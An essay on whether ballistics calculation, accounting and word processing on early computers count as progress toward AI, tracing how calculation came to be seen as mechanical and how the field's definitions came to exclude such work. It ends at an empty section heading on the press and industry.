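# Whether early computing milestones such as ballistics, accounting and word processing count as progress toward artificial intelligence

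## The question, and what early computers did in ballistics, accounting and word processing

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that tries to make machines do what takes intelligence in people. The field was named in 1955, and the name now also refers to the systems it produces. Electronic computers appeared about ten years earlier and were used to calculate artillery tables. In the following decades, they took on accounting and much of the work of producing typed documents. Hardly anyone now considers these uses progress toward AI.

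One argument is that these milestones were progress toward AI. Calculating a shell's path took trained people who were good at mathematics. On this view, a machine that does the same job is doing what AI researchers set out to make machines do, and people deny that it is AI only because they raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. If so, AI has been advancing since the 1940s and has come further than most people admit.

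People disagree about whether early computing milestones such as ballistics, accounting and word processing count as progress toward AI. A milestone here is a task that machines come to do well enough to replace or match people at it. Those who count these milestones as progress don't think that a payroll program is a mind. A machine that would match people across most or all kinds of mental work is usually called artificial general intelligence (AGI), though definitions differ, and no machine of the 1940s or 1950s came close to it. The early programs were narrow systems: each performed one task or a small family of tasks, and people had to rebuild it before it could do anything else. A system's generality is the range of different tasks it can do without such rebuilding. Whether the early milestones count as progress depends a good deal on what the machines did. In accounting, for example,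 computers took over much of the work, but not all of it.

### Ballistics

A gunner who cannot see the target has to look up the barrel's angle in a firing table. *Faster, Faster*, the ENIAC chapter of the computing history *Reckoners*, explains that a firing table lists firing angles and the range each one gives for one type of gun and shell. It also gives the speed at impact, and supplementary tables correct for crosswind, weather and the rotation of the earth. During the Second World War, the US Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory (BRL), at Aberdeen in Maryland, had to supply such tables for a stream of new weapons and fell behind.

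Air resistance makes firing tables laborious to calculate. In a vacuum, a schoolbook formula gives a shell's range. But air resistance depends on the shell's speed and also changes it, so no formula gives the path directly. People with the job title "computer" therefore divided the flight into short intervals, treated the forces as constant within each one, and worked forward from the muzzle.

Take a shell that leaves the barrel at 500 metres per second at an angle of 45 degrees, and suppose that the air slows it by 0.0001 times the square of its speed. Write *v* for the speed, *v_x* and *v_y* for its horizontal and vertical parts, and *x* and *y* for the distance and height. With steps of 0.1 second, every step applies the same four rules:

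- new *v_x* = *v_x* − (0.0001 × *v* × *v_x*) × 0.1
- new *v_y* = *v_y* − (9.81 + 0.0001 × *v* × *v_y*) × 0.1
- new *x* = *x* + *v_x* × 0.1
- new *y* = *y* + *v_y* × 0.1

The shell leaves the muzzle at 500 metres per second, with forward and upward speeds of 353.6 each. Drag against the shell's motion is 0.0001 × 500², or 25 metres per second per second, which slows it by 17.7 in each direction. Gravity adds 9.81 to the upward slowing. Over a tenth of a second, the forward speed drops by 1.8 metres per second and the upward speed by 2.7, while the shell travels about 35.4 metres forward and 35.4 metres up.

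For the second step, the computer must recalculate the speed as the square root of 351.8² + 350.8², which is 496.8. Drag has fallen to 24.7. The forward speed now drops by 1.7, and the upward speed again drops by 2.7.

| Time (s) | Distance (m) | Height (m) | Forward speed (m/s) | Upward speed (m/s) | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 353.6 | 353.6 | 500.0 |
| 0.1 | 35.4 | 35.4 | 351.8 | 350.8 | 496.8 |
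| 0.2 | 70.5 | 70.4 | 350.0 | 348.1 | 493.6 |

The calculation is simple but long. A 60-second flight takes 600 such steps, each with five multiplications and a square root, and a mistake in one step makes every later step wrong.

The real procedure was more complicated, because drag does not follow a neat square law and the air thins with height. The historian Bullynck describes a method the Army took from the mathematician Moulton, in which the human computer repeated the same pattern of arithmetic until the numbers stopped changing. The method was too mathematical for the ordinary artilleryman, so in the early 1920s officers turned it into step-by-step manuals with worked examples and blank forms. One line of the instructions accounts for the thinning air with the rule log₁₀ *H* = −0.000045*y*, which makes drag at 1,000 metres about 90 per cent of drag at ground level. The computer looked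 up or calculated the value of *H*, wrote it in the box and went on to the next step.

*The ENIAC Story* (Weik, 1961), an account from inside the laboratory, compares three ways of calculating the trajectory of a shell that spends 60 seconds in the air. A skilled person with a desk calculator needed about 20 hours. The differential analyser, a mechanical device, needed 15 minutes. ENIAC, the electronic computer that the Army paid for to speed up this job, needed 30 seconds.

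Sources differ on how long a person took to calculate a trajectory. The University of Pennsylvania's *The Need for Speed* gives 12 hours, the American Physical Society gives up to 40, and *Faster, Faster* gives only "at least several hours". Presumably they refer to different trajectories or different standards of precision. Using the figures of 12 and 40 hours, ENIAC was roughly 1,400 to 4,800 times faster. Weik's numbers give 2,400, and the simplified shell above suggests that they are about right. Twenty hours over 600 steps is two minutes a step, which is believable for someone using a desk calculator and copying results onto a sheet. ENIAC took 2.6 milliseconds to multiply and about 25 to find a square root, so the same 600 steps would have taken it about 24 seconds. The close match with Weik's numbers is partly luck, since the real method used different steps.

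The differential analyser calculated firing tables without doing arithmetic. Vannevar Bush's design, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, represented each quantity by the turning of a shaft and added up continuous change with a small wheel that rode on a rotating disc. Kempf (1961), in *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps*, the official history, dates the installation at Aberdeen to 1935 and the first two firing tables from it to mid-1936, so machines started on this work a decade before ENIAC. ENIAC was contracted in June 1943 and dedicated in February 1946, too late for the war. Two analysers running day and night produced the wartime tables, along with human computers, many of them recent graduates of women's colleges. The electronic machine that John Mauchly proposed in 1942 would return to the numerical method that those women used, with circuits doing the sums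 and passing the results along.

The thirty-second figure also leaves out preparation. ENIAC was at first programmed with cables and switches, and according to *Faster, Faster*, setting it up for a typical problem took at least a day. Weik gives a figure of weeks, including checking. A person at a desk might well have finished a single trajectory sooner. ENIAC saved time when the laboratory needed the same calculation hundreds of times with different starting numbers, as a firing table requires. In 1948 the laboratory changed the wiring so that operators could set programs on banks of switches, which cut the set-up time to hours.

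ENIAC ran one narrow program at a time, but it was fairly general within arithmetic because operators could rearrange its cables to run a different program. The same U.S. Army Ordnance Corps history lists weather prediction, atomic energy calculations, cosmic ray studies and wind tunnel design among its uses before the Army switched it off in October 1955.

The laboratory's guide for staff who wanted to bring it problems records in unusual detail the work that people still had to do. In that guide, *Preparation of Problems for the BRL Calculating Machines*, Harrison, Holberton and Lotkin (1949) warn that the machine does not solve a problem in the ordinary sense of "solve". It executes a sequence of arithmetic operations that a person has laid down. It can also choose between two sequences, using what they call a discrimination order, if a person has supplied the test, which must depend on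 whether some number is positive or negative. In the trajectory example, such an order would stop the run when the height drops below zero, because the shell has landed.

The customer or the coder had to do everything else. They devised the method, reduced it to addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots, and specified which results to print. They also had to estimate the range of every quantity in advance, because ENIAC could not move its own decimal point. Before the machine could start, they worked a sample by hand so that the laboratory could check the coding and the machine's results.

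### Accounting

Accounting involves little arithmetic but a great many records. To post a day's cheques, a bank clerk finds the account for each cheque, subtracts the amount and checks whether the balance has fallen below zero. An account that opens at $240.00, receives a deposit of $100.00 and pays a cheque for $35.50 closes at $304.50. Payroll is similar. The clerk multiplies hours by rate, subtracts tax and other deductions, writes the payslip and adds the figures to the year's totals. Each record takes only a moment, but the clerk has to repeat the work for every employee every week without mixing up people who share a name.

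ENIAC, built to compute trajectories, was poorly suited to bookkeeping. It took about 0.6 seconds to read a punched card, long enough for some 230 multiplications at its original speed, but posting a cheque needs only one subtraction. Harrison and colleagues warned that when a job involves much reading and printing but little computing, the card equipment limits the speed of the whole job and the fast electronics are wasted. For large quantities of data they recommended the laboratory's slower relay calculators, which IBM had built around card handling.

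Banks therefore needed to speed up the reading. By the early 1960s American banks were printing account numbers along the bottom of cheques in magnetic ink, which a machine could read without a clerk copying them onto cards. Halacy (1962) writes in *Computers*, a popular book of the time, that more than an hour of human bookkeeping could now be done in less than thirty seconds. This is a journalist's figure, given without naming a bank or the number of bookkeepers. If it is accurate and refers to one bookkeeper, the gain was at least 120-fold. That is much smaller than ENIAC's gain, as expected when handling paper takes most of the time, but Americans wrote 14 billion cheques in 1961, about 38 million a day.

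Accounting also had a longer history with machines than ballistics did. Burroughs produced an adding machine in 1885, and Herman Hollerith's punched-card equipment handled the US census of 1890. By the 1930s, according to *Military Roots*, a chapter of the history *Creating the Computer*, IBM dominated the market for machines that could sort, add and compare data on cards, and the new social security system was an important source of business. Machines were already doing most adding up before anyone built an electronic computer. But a desk calculator, as Kempf points out, needs a person to feed it numbers and write down each result before going on to the next stage. The electronic computer took over that work, carrying figures from one operation to another in the right order. The first commercial computers, according to *Military Roots*, were copies or adaptations of machines for military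 users, so banks and the artillery used closely related computers.

Some of the work the new machines did had never been anyone's job. Halacy tells of the Swedish children's author Astrid Lindgren, who received an extra 9,000 kronor in royalties for one year's library loans, calculated from 850,000 loans in thousands of schools and libraries. That is about one öre, a hundredth of a krona, per loan. Clerks could have done the sums, but paying them would probably have cost more than the royalties, so without a computer the bookkeeping would not have been done. "Took over" is the wrong verb for cases like this. That may help or hurt the argument, depending on whether progress means replacing people or doing more than they could.

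People still handled the rules and the exceptions. They decided whether a payment was a wage or an expense, what the tax law required, and whether to honour an overdrawn cheque because the customer was good for the money. Halacy mentions computers that evaluated staff and set salaries "on a strictly logical basis", but someone had to write down the logic. He also describes a man who manipulated the controls of a large stock-market computer, "made" himself a quarter of a million dollars and ended up in jail. The computer's arithmetic was presumably correct, so only a person who knew what the accounts were supposed to represent could notice that something was wrong with the money.

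### Word processing

Word processing came later and is the least clear-cut of the three cases. In a blog post about automation and jobs, the economist Cochrane recalls the typing pools of the 1950s and 1960s, large rooms where women typed documents. They often retyped existing ones, using a few sheets of carbon paper, because there was no other way to get copies. One of his readers points out the skill this required, since a typist had to finish an entire page without an error or start it again, while someone using a word processor can go back and correct any number of mistakes.

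Word processors differ from ordinary typewriters in that they store text. IBM's magnetic-tape typewriter, which went on sale in 1964, recorded keystrokes on tape as it typed them on the page. The typist backed up and typed over any error, and the machine then typed a clean copy by itself. Later word processors put the text on a screen, and programs did the same on personal computers, which could also do other things. Another of Cochrane's readers worked as a proofreader at Northern Telecom, where revising a document meant cutting up the old one, pasting in new directions and taking the result to the typing pool. Within his first year he had a small computer with the word-processing program WordStar. The typing pool was gone eighteen months after he arrived, though by his account nobody in it lost her job.

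Once the text is in storage, the program can lay it out. The simplest rule for breaking lines is to keep adding words until the next one would not fit. Suppose a line holds 20 characters and the sentence is "The shipment will leave on Monday morning". The first three words take 17 characters, and "leave" with its space would make 23, so the line ends at "will". The next line holds "leave on Monday", and "morning" goes on a third. If the author then adds "not" after "will", the first line would need 21 characters, so the program moves "not" to the second line. That line becomes "not leave on Monday", which fits at 19 characters, and "morning" stays on the third. A typist would have had to retype the page. The program only has to compare a few pairs of numbers, the kind of choice that ENIAC made with a discrimination order.

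The change reverses the meaning of the sentence, and the procedure does not detect this. A basic spelling checker only looks up each word in a stored list and marks those it does not find. If the author types "now" for "not", the checker marks neither word because both are on the list, and the customer reads that the goods will now leave on Monday. Good typists caught such mistakes at least some of the time because they read for meaning.

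It is also unclear how much of the typing the word processor took over. Cochrane's list of what emptied the typing pools begins with the copier, which is not a computer, followed by the fax machine and then the word processor. Cochrane also says, in reply to a reader, that people now type their own first drafts, so that work passed from secretaries to professors and lawyers. The word processor eliminated the repeated retyping of the same page and the fussy work of fitting the text back into lines.

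### The argument in numbered form

Set out as premises, the argument runs:

1. The work took intelligence when people did it.
2. Machines took it over.
3. Making machines do such work is progress toward AI.
4. People did not count it as progress, because the standard moved after each success.

Conclusion: AI progress has been under way since the 1940s and is further along than people admit.

This argument is a reconstruction from several writers. Weber (2021) comes closest to stating it in full, in *Relax. Machines Already Took Our Jobs*, an essay for the Computer History Museum. Weber holds that nearly all computing meets the older definitions of AI, including John McCarthy's 1955 definition of the problem as making a machine behave in ways that people would call intelligent in a human. His first example is the human computers who lost their work to electronic computers. He lists payroll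 among the "dull but useful" sorts of machine intelligence that nobody notices, and he blames this neglect partly on the AI effect, the tendency to stop calling a task a sign of intelligence once machines can do it. But he stops short of the argument's conclusion. He says that machines as smart as people were still science fiction when he wrote, and his point is that smart machines already play a larger part in ordinary life than people see. He mentions word processing only as a product of Douglas Engelbart's laboratory, which aimed to amplify what people could do rather than replace them.

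Premise 2 is the one we can test against the historical record, but the result depends on what "it" means. If "it" means all the work that went into a firing table, from measuring how shells fly to choosing a method and deciding how far to trust the answer, then machines did not take it over in the 1940s. They took over even the arithmetic only under certain conditions. Harrison and colleagues work through a sample job, a table of some 5,000 values that would have taken ENIAC two full days including set-up and testing, and conclude that it should go to people if enough of them are free. One reason is that a person can find a cube root in a printed table faster than a coder can arrange for a machine to calculate it. They also say that no machine is suitable for jobs of a few hours.

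If "the work" means routine computation, carrying out steps that people have fully specified beforehand, premise 2 is true. It holds with little qualification for trajectories and ledgers, although machines had begun doing both kinds of work well before 1940. It is only partly true of typing. But premise 1 must then also be about routine computation, which makes it much easier to deny. The argument fails if the intelligence it cites belongs to the ballistician's whole job but the machine succeeded only at filling in the form.

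A defender can reasonably reply that the women who computed trajectories did not choose the method either. They received it from mathematicians and officers on a printed sheet, much as ENIAC received it from a coder, and nobody concludes that they worked without intelligence. The machine did take over their job, though not the ballistician's. Kempf, writing in 1961, says within two pages both that computers let people do "mental work beyond the capacity" of the brain and that they "definitely are not electronic brains", because a human mind must first find the way to solve the problem. By that test, most of the human computers would not have been thinking "in the creative sense" either. Premise 1 still depends on whether working through the form required intelligence or people merely used theirs to do it.

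## How calculation came to be seen as mechanical, and why AI was defined without it

According to premise 1, calculating trajectories and keeping ledgers took intelligence when people did it. In 1800 most educated people would probably have agreed, but by the 1940s many would not have. The change began with a set of mathematical tables, before anyone had built an electronic computer, so those machines did not cause it.

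### De Prony's logarithm factory

In the 1790s the French government was replacing its units of measurement with decimal ones, including a decimal division of the right angle that made the existing trigonometric tables useless. Gaspard de Prony, the engineer who ran the national land survey, received orders to produce new tables on a scale that nobody had attempted, and he realised that he would not live to finish them with the usual methods. According to *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, an address he gave in 1824, he was in a second-hand bookshop when he opened Adam Smith's *Wealth of Nations* at the chapter on the division of labour. Smith describes there how pin-makers split their work into small operations, and de Prony decided to manufacture logarithms in the same way.

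Four or five mathematicians chose the formulas. Seven or eight experienced calculators turned the formulas into starting numbers. Seventy or eighty workers then produced nearly everything in the tables, and to get the job they only had to know how to add, subtract and write legibly.

The method of differences made this possible by replacing multiplication with repeated addition. Take the formula *x*² + *x* + 41:

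| *x* | Value | Gap to the next value | Growth of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 43 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 47 | 6 | 2 |
| 3 | 53 | 8 | 2 |
| 4 | 61 | 10 | 2 |

Anyone who has the top line can continue the table without knowing the formula. They add 2 to the last gap to get the next gap, then add that to the last value, so the value after 61 is 71.

Logarithms are less regular. From 100 to 104, they rise by 0.00432, 0.00428, 0.00424 and 0.00420, so each gap is smaller than the one before by about 0.00004, though not exactly. De Prony's workers therefore kept four or five columns of gaps, and gaps between gaps. The experienced calculators worked out a new top line for every sheet, so that small errors could not build up for long, and the workers filled in the other ninety-nine lines. De Prony reported that each worker did 900 to 1,000 additions or subtractions a day, and that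 almost none knew anything of the theory. He added that the sheets with the fewest mistakes came from the people with the most limited intelligence, whose existence he called automatic.

That last remark is somewhat doubtful. De Prony made it almost thirty years after the work, without giving any counts or explaining how he judged his workers' intelligence. His other figures are also hard to reconcile. The tables hold about 2.3 million numbers, and the workshop calculated everything twice. If 75 people had each done 950 sums a day, they would have finished in about 65 working days, but the project ran from 1793 to about 1796. Salary lists suggest that the office employed perhaps 20 or 25 calculators at a time, which is more plausible. People who did not understand logarithms do seem to have produced accurate ones, since the astronomer Delambre spent months testing the tables and praised them.

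The English mathematician Charles Babbage went further, reasoning that if people could do the work without understanding it, perhaps wheels could too. In an 1822 letter to the chemist Humphry Davy, he proposed that the experienced calculators give their starting numbers to an engine, which would cut the staff from 96 to 12. He had already built a small model that could tabulate *x*² + *x* + 41. It produced thirty values, containing 82 digits, in two and a half minutes. That was roughly as fast as a friend could copy them down, but Babbage expected the model to keep up that pace for as long as anyone liked.

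Babbage also had wages in mind. In *On the economy of machinery and manufactures* (1832), he argued that the division of labour lets an employer buy exactly as much skill as each process needs, in mental as well as mechanical work. A man who can earn eight or ten shillings a day tempering needles should not turn a wheel when someone else will do it for sixpence. By the same reasoning, a good mathematician should not do simple sums. Babbage wrote that the calculations of de Prony's workers "may almost be termed mechanical", though they had used nothing more complicated than a pen. In his memoirs, he traced the idea of a calculating machine to an evening at Cambridge when he sat half asleep over a table of logarithms, so de Prony may have given him the argument for the engine rather than the idea.

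### How calculation lost its standing

In *Calculation and the Division of Labor, 1750-1950*, the historian Daston argues that calculation fell in status from intellectual to mechanical work between about 1800 and 1970. People still spoke of it with respect at the start of that period. When the Astronomical Society gave Babbage a gold medal in the 1820s, the speaker praised him for substituting "mechanical performance for an intellectual process", which implies that he considered calculation intellectual work.

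Quickness at sums also lost its prestige. Biographers had told stories of the young Euler, Gauss and Ampère doing astonishing sums in their heads, and treated these as early signs of mathematical genius. By the end of the nineteenth century, psychologists insisted that great mathematicians were rarely great calculators, and fast calculators were performing in variety shows. In the 1890s the psychologist Alfred Binet tested a calculating prodigy against four cashiers from the Bon Marché department store in Paris. The prodigy won on long problems, but the best cashier beat him at multiplying by small numbers.

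Calculation lost this standing well before machines took over much of it. The Thomas Arithmometer, the first calculating machine to sell in any quantity, came into wide use only in the 1870s, and the insurance firms that were its main buyers complained that it often broke down. A French survey of 1933 found that scientists still mostly calculated in their heads, using pen, paper and printed tables. The low opinion of calculation came more from how employers organised the work and whom they hired than from machines. Observatories and government offices replaced well-paid human computers who worked at home with schoolboys at desks, and later with unmarried women, who cost less.

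The work still took a great deal of mental effort. In 1837 the human computers of the British *Nautical Almanac*, the government's tables for navigators, rebelled against an extra hour of work a day and complained of the "oppressive and tedious application of the mind". Punched-card machines did not end the strain. Georges Bolle, head of accounting at a large French railway, thought the women who punched his cards could manage six and a half hours a day, and only for fourteen days in a row each month. A day's work was 300 cards of 45 columns, or one column every 1.7 seconds. A typist could let her mind wander once typing became automatic, but the operator of a calculating machine had to keep checking names and figures. Psychologists of the time regarded sustained attention to dull work as the highest exercise of the will. In that sense the women were using their minds more intensely than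 ever in a job their employers called mechanical.

Other people had to think harder about how to arrange the work. Before the machines came, the superintendent of the *Almanac* would tell one man to "do the Moon Transit" and get the finished pages four or five months later. In the early 1930s he divided the same job among six or seven people and gave them 100 to 120 separate sets of instructions. Preparing work for the machines and their operators took 20 to 30 per cent of the whole calculation. Bolle's motto was "First organize, then mechanize". Daston sees this planning as a rehearsal for computer programming, and the division of labour is the same as that between ENIAC and its coders.

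In a review of Matthew Jones's history of calculating machines, Daston (2018) agrees with Jones that these machines did not immediately suggest the idea of AI. People mostly concluded that calculation was not a form of intelligence, rather than that machines might be intelligent.

### Whether the work took intelligence

By 1950 this view of calculation was so familiar that Alan Turing could use it to explain what a computer was. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the paper that proposed his imitation test for machines, describes a human computer who follows fixed rules and has "no authority to deviate from them in any detail". The rules come in a book, which changes with each new job. Turing explains that a digital computer is a machine meant to do whatever such a person could do. His description fits the Army's printed forms for firing tables well, since the person filling them in only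 had to carry out decisions already made.

Real clerks also deciphered bad handwriting and noticed when a total looked wrong. So premise 1 is true if it only means that people used their intelligence on the job, as they also do when stacking shelves. To support the claim that machines made progress toward AI by taking over the job, premise 1 has to mean that the job can't be done without intelligence. A machine's success can't settle whether that is true, because people can conclude from it either that the machine has some intelligence or that the job doesn't require any, depending on what they already believe.

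In de Prony's workshop, people who knew nothing about logarithms produced good ones by following a pattern of additions. This suggests that the understanding was in the pattern and in the people who devised it. The workshop is evidence against the stronger version of premise 1, and because it used no machine, people could accept that evidence without seeing a machine succeed.

The evidence is imperfect, however, because people judged the work partly by the status and pay of those who did it, and low pay is a poor measure of how much thought a job takes. The women whom the *Almanac* hired in the 1930s had passed a competitive examination that included mathematics, and two of them needed three months of private tuition each before they could convert planetary positions on their machines. A defender of the argument can also point out that addition did not change between 1700 and 1900, so if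 people stopped seeing it as intellectual and came to see it as mechanical, the standard moved. That seems right, but premise 4 describes people raising the standard because a machine has met it, and most of this change happened before a machine had met the standard.

Another reply is that a system made of mindless steps can be intelligent. A nerve cell doesn't understand arithmetic any better than a relay does, yet people think. Researchers of the period took this idea seriously. *Conjoined Twins*, by the historian Haigh in Communications of the ACM, recounts how Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had described nerve cells as on-off switches, equivalent to statements in formal logic. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI, held that a person is no more and no less determinate than a computer, because genes supply the first program and experience the rest. *Will the computer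 outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in the business magazine *Fortune*, reports this as the view of the field's optimists.

The reply rebuts the argument that a firing table took no intelligence simply because each addition was mindless, but it doesn't show that the whole calculation was intelligent. A mechanical loom also works by mindless steps, and few people would call it intelligent. If brains are intelligent and looms are not, the difference must lie in how the steps fit together. The trajectory calculation fits them together very simply, by repeating the same few rules 600 times until the shell lands.

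More ambitious versions of the reply claim that thinking is nothing but information processing. Bender's encyclopaedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes Edward Feigenbaum, a student of Simon's, who in 1963 called this the "working hypothesis" of AI researchers. Bender treats it as a metaphor that has come to seem like a fact, and points out that earlier writers compared the nervous system with hydraulic machinery and with a piano. The modest point about mindless parts does not depend on the hypothesis, but without something like it there is no reason to think that a ledger program and a bookkeeper's mind are doing the same kind of thing.

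Premise 1 is therefore true of the people who did the work but probably not of the work itself, at least once someone had broken it down into a form or a book of rules. Early computers may still have counted as thinking machines by the standards of their day, and later researchers may have stopped classifying them that way.

### From giant brains to a named field

Some people did count early computing milestones as progress toward artificial intelligence. In 1945, in the first description of the design that most computers still follow, the mathematician John von Neumann called the machine's basic switching elements neurons, its larger parts organs and its store of numbers a memory. Only "memory" is still in everyday use, and it no longer sounds like a comparison with living things. Von Neumann was then in touch with a group that hoped to start a "Teleological Society" to explore the idea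 that organisms and machines were basically equivalent. The society never met, but its ideas spread as cybernetics, the study of how living and mechanical systems steer themselves toward goals.

Edmund Berkeley went further in *Giant Brains, or Machines That Think* (1949), the first popular book about computers. Berkeley had been an executive in insurance, a business that depended on large numbers of clerks. He counted a machine as a mechanical brain if it handled information, moved it from one part of itself to another, and had flexible control over the order of its operations. ENIAC meets all three conditions, the third through its discrimination orders, and so does a computer that runs a payroll. A desk calculator fails the third because a person has to decide what it does next.

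The definition also covers machines that hardly anyone would call intelligent. Berkeley told his readers how to build a thinking machine called Simon out of relays, two light bulbs and two homemade paper-tape readers. If what Simon does counts as thinking, then what the trajectory program does certainly counts too, but thinking is then a less impressive achievement. Berkeley seems to have accepted that. He thought brains and computers differed in complexity, not in kind, and he expected computers to catch up and go on to translate languages, recognise speech and give psychological therapy.

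Berkeley's definition was never a shared standard, and others at the time were more careful. Von Neumann avoided calling computers brains, and in his last, unfinished lectures he concluded that nerve cells mix digital and analogue operation and so are not simply switches. Turing thought it would be another fifty years before educated people accepted talk of thinking machines.

The name "artificial intelligence" first appears in a 1955 proposal for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. John McCarthy, a mathematician there, wrote it with Marvin Minsky, Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM. The Rockefeller Foundation gave them $7,500. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. They wanted to find out how to make machines use language, form concepts, improve themselves and solve "kinds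 of problems now reserved for humans".

The word "now" excludes most of ballistics and accounting, because by 1955 these were no longer reserved for humans. Machines had been computing firing tables for twenty years, and punched-card machines had been adding up accounts for even longer. McCarthy's broader definition in the same proposal, which covers behaviour that people would call intelligent in a human, has a similar effect because people had stopped considering calculation intelligent by 1955. In the 1820s, when Babbage got his medal, the same definition might well have covered his engine.

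What the researchers went on to build is better evidence of what they meant by "artificial intelligence" than the wording of their grant application. Bender describes the name as a marketing term from the start. It grouped research on programming languages, artificial neurons and other topics that had little in common, and it kept the group apart from cybernetics and its leading figure, Norbert Wiener.

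### What Newell and Simon built

Newell and Simon came to the workshop with the Logic Theorist, a program they had already worked out on paper. Simon had told his students that he and Newell had "invented a thinking machine" over Christmas. The program proved theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead tried to derive mathematics from logic. The National Research Council's *Developments in Artificial Intelligence* (1999) reports that many people regard the Logic Theorist as the first successful AI program.

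One of the easier theorems states that if a claim *p* implies its own opposite, then *p* is false. The proof takes three steps:

1. Start from the axiom "if *A* or *A*, then *A*".
2. Put "not *p*" in place of *A*, which gives "if not *p* or not *p*, then not *p*".
3. In this system "*p* implies *q*" is shorthand for "not *p* or *q*", so rewrite "not *p* or not *p*" as "*p* implies not *p*". The result is the theorem.

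These steps are just as mechanical as adding one gap to another in de Prony's tables. But nobody told the program which axiom to start from or what to put in place of *A*. It had to search through possible sequences of steps, using rules of thumb to abandon those that looked hopeless. These rules could fail, so the program might not find a proof, whereas ENIAC's coders knew in advance that their method would calculate where the shell landed.

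The best reason for treating the Logic Theorist as something new is that it found the steps of a proof itself, whereas in routine computation people supply the steps. The distinction is less sharp than it looks, because people had specified the program's search rules as fully as ENIAC's coders specified their arithmetic. But finding a proof requires something of a person that filling in a form does not, and the program succeeded at some of it. For at least one theorem, its proof was shorter and more elegant than the one in *Principia*.

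Haigh sees the founding of AI as a retreat from the claim, made by Berkeley and others, that every digital computer was already thinking. The founders claimed instead that only certain activities counted as thinking, such as learning, forming concepts, using language and being creative, all of which were hard to program. According to Haigh, who paraphrases Simon rather than quoting him, Simon believed that a computer was thinking when it proved a theorem but not when it solved a differential equation numerically or processed a payroll. By this standard, neither ballistics nor accounting counts as thinking, since working out a shell's path in short steps is a way of solving a differential equation numerically.

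*Computers and Thought*, a collection that Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman published in 1963, shows what AI had come to include and exclude. The field had no textbooks yet, so the collection probably shaped many of its courses. Its sections cover game playing, theorem proving, answering questions in ordinary language, pattern recognition, learning and decision making, but none covers numerical calculation or record-keeping.

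Office work could still count as artificial intelligence if it involved judgement. Burck describes a program by Geoffrey Clarkson that imitated an investment officer at a trust. Clarkson studied how the officer appraised the market and chose shares, turned his methods into rules, and in several tests predicted his portfolios down to the number of shares of each company. Payroll was also office work, but its rules were already written down, whereas Clarkson had to discover the rules the officer used.

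### Two definitions that treat payroll differently

Later definitions from inside the field set different boundaries. In 1968 Minsky defined AI as the science of making machines do things that "would require intelligence if done by men". Read literally, this seems to include payroll, since payroll clerks needed schooling and concentration, and no employer would have hired someone who could not follow the rules. But the word "require" causes the same trouble as in premise 1. If clerks used intelligence for work that didn't require it, the definition excludes payroll. Burck reports that Minsky listed the field's problems as search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction, so he doesn't seem to have had payroll in mind, whatever his definition allows.

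In a 1983 textbook, Elaine Rich defined AI as the study of how to make computers do things that people currently do better. This avoids the question of what intelligence is and gives a clear answer for any task and date. Designing a machine to calculate firing tables would have been AI research in 1930 but not in 1936, because by then the differential analyser was already doing the job faster than people could. Rich's definition works well for listing what to do next, but a task leaves the field as soon as someone succeeds at it. AI can therefore never have any finished achievements, which makes the definition a poor way to record progress.

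| Definition | Firing tables | Payroll | Proving theorems in 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley (1949) | Included | Included | Included |
| Dartmouth, "now reserved for humans" (1955) | Excluded | Mostly excluded | Included |
| Minsky (1968) | Depends on "require" | Depends on "require" | Included |
| Rich (1983) | Included until the mid-1930s | Included until machines did it better | Included at the time |

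Word processing is an awkward case for all of these definitions. In 1955 retyping a page was still reserved for humans, who were better at it than machines, so a machine that typed clean copies by itself would have been AI by Rich's rule and arguably by the Dartmouth definition. Nobody in the field seems to have wanted to build one. A machine that stores and repeats keystrokes isn't hard to design, and the founders were interested in what was hard to program. When IBM's magnetic-tape typewriter appeared in 1964, word processing had no place in the field, so nobody had to remove it.

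### When the label followed the laboratory

The boundary of AI has not always separated routine computation from something more like thought, since some similar methods ended up on opposite sides of it. In 1959 Edsger Dijkstra published a method for finding the shortest route as a contribution to ordinary computing, and nobody called it AI. In 1968 a team at the Stanford Research Institute published a closely related method, A* (pronounced "A star"), which they had developed for a robot named Shakey. A* became a standard AI technique, and its three inventors became prominent in the field.

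A* differs from Dijkstra's method only in adding an estimate of the distance still to go, such as the straight-line distance. For example, a traveller can take a road from the start to B, 2 km away, or to C, 3 km away. The goal is another 9 km by road from B and another 4 km from C. Dijkstra's method always examines the unexamined place nearest the start, so it examines B, then C, and then finds the goal at 7 km. If the estimates are 8 km from B and 4 km from C, the totals for A* are 10 and 7 km, so it goes to C and reaches the goal at 7 km without examining B. If every estimate is zero, A* is the same as Dijkstra's method.

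A* seems to have counted as AI more because people in an AI laboratory invented it for a robot than because of its estimate. The estimate is a rule of thumb, like those in the Logic Theorist, and it can save a lot of work by letting the program use some knowledge of the world. But it is hard to believe that adding one number makes a computer think.

Linear programming is an even clearer case. Suppose a workshop earns $30 on a table and $20 on a chair. A table takes two hours of carpentry and one of finishing, a chair takes one of each, and the workshop has 100 hours of carpentry and 80 of finishing. Making only tables earns $1,500 and making only chairs earns $1,600. The best plan is 20 tables and 60 chairs, which uses all the hours and earns $1,800. George Dantzig's method finds the best plan for such problems even with thousands of products and limits. A manager who could do this in her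 head would seem very clever, and *Computers and Thought* had a section on decision making. But linear programming belonged to operations research, the mathematical study of how to run organisations, and according to Haigh nobody branded it as AI.

Research groups sorted themselves in the same way. Minsky, McCarthy, Newell and Simon, who founded the three leading American centres for AI at MIT, Stanford and what became Carnegie Mellon, favoured programs that manipulate symbols. All four had won the Turing Award, the main prize in computer science, by the mid-1970s. Newell later recalled that researchers working on continuous systems, his name for approaches such as artificial neural networks, ended up in electrical engineering departments, while the AI researchers went to computer science. The Dartmouth proposal had included neural networks among its topics, and nearly everything now called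 AI is built from them.

If the AI label depended partly on who did the work and in which department, then the fact that nobody called payroll AI is weak evidence that it contributed nothing to AI. That helps the argument, but it also means payroll could have lacked the label without anyone changing the standard for what counts as AI, which weakens the argument.

### What the press and the industry said

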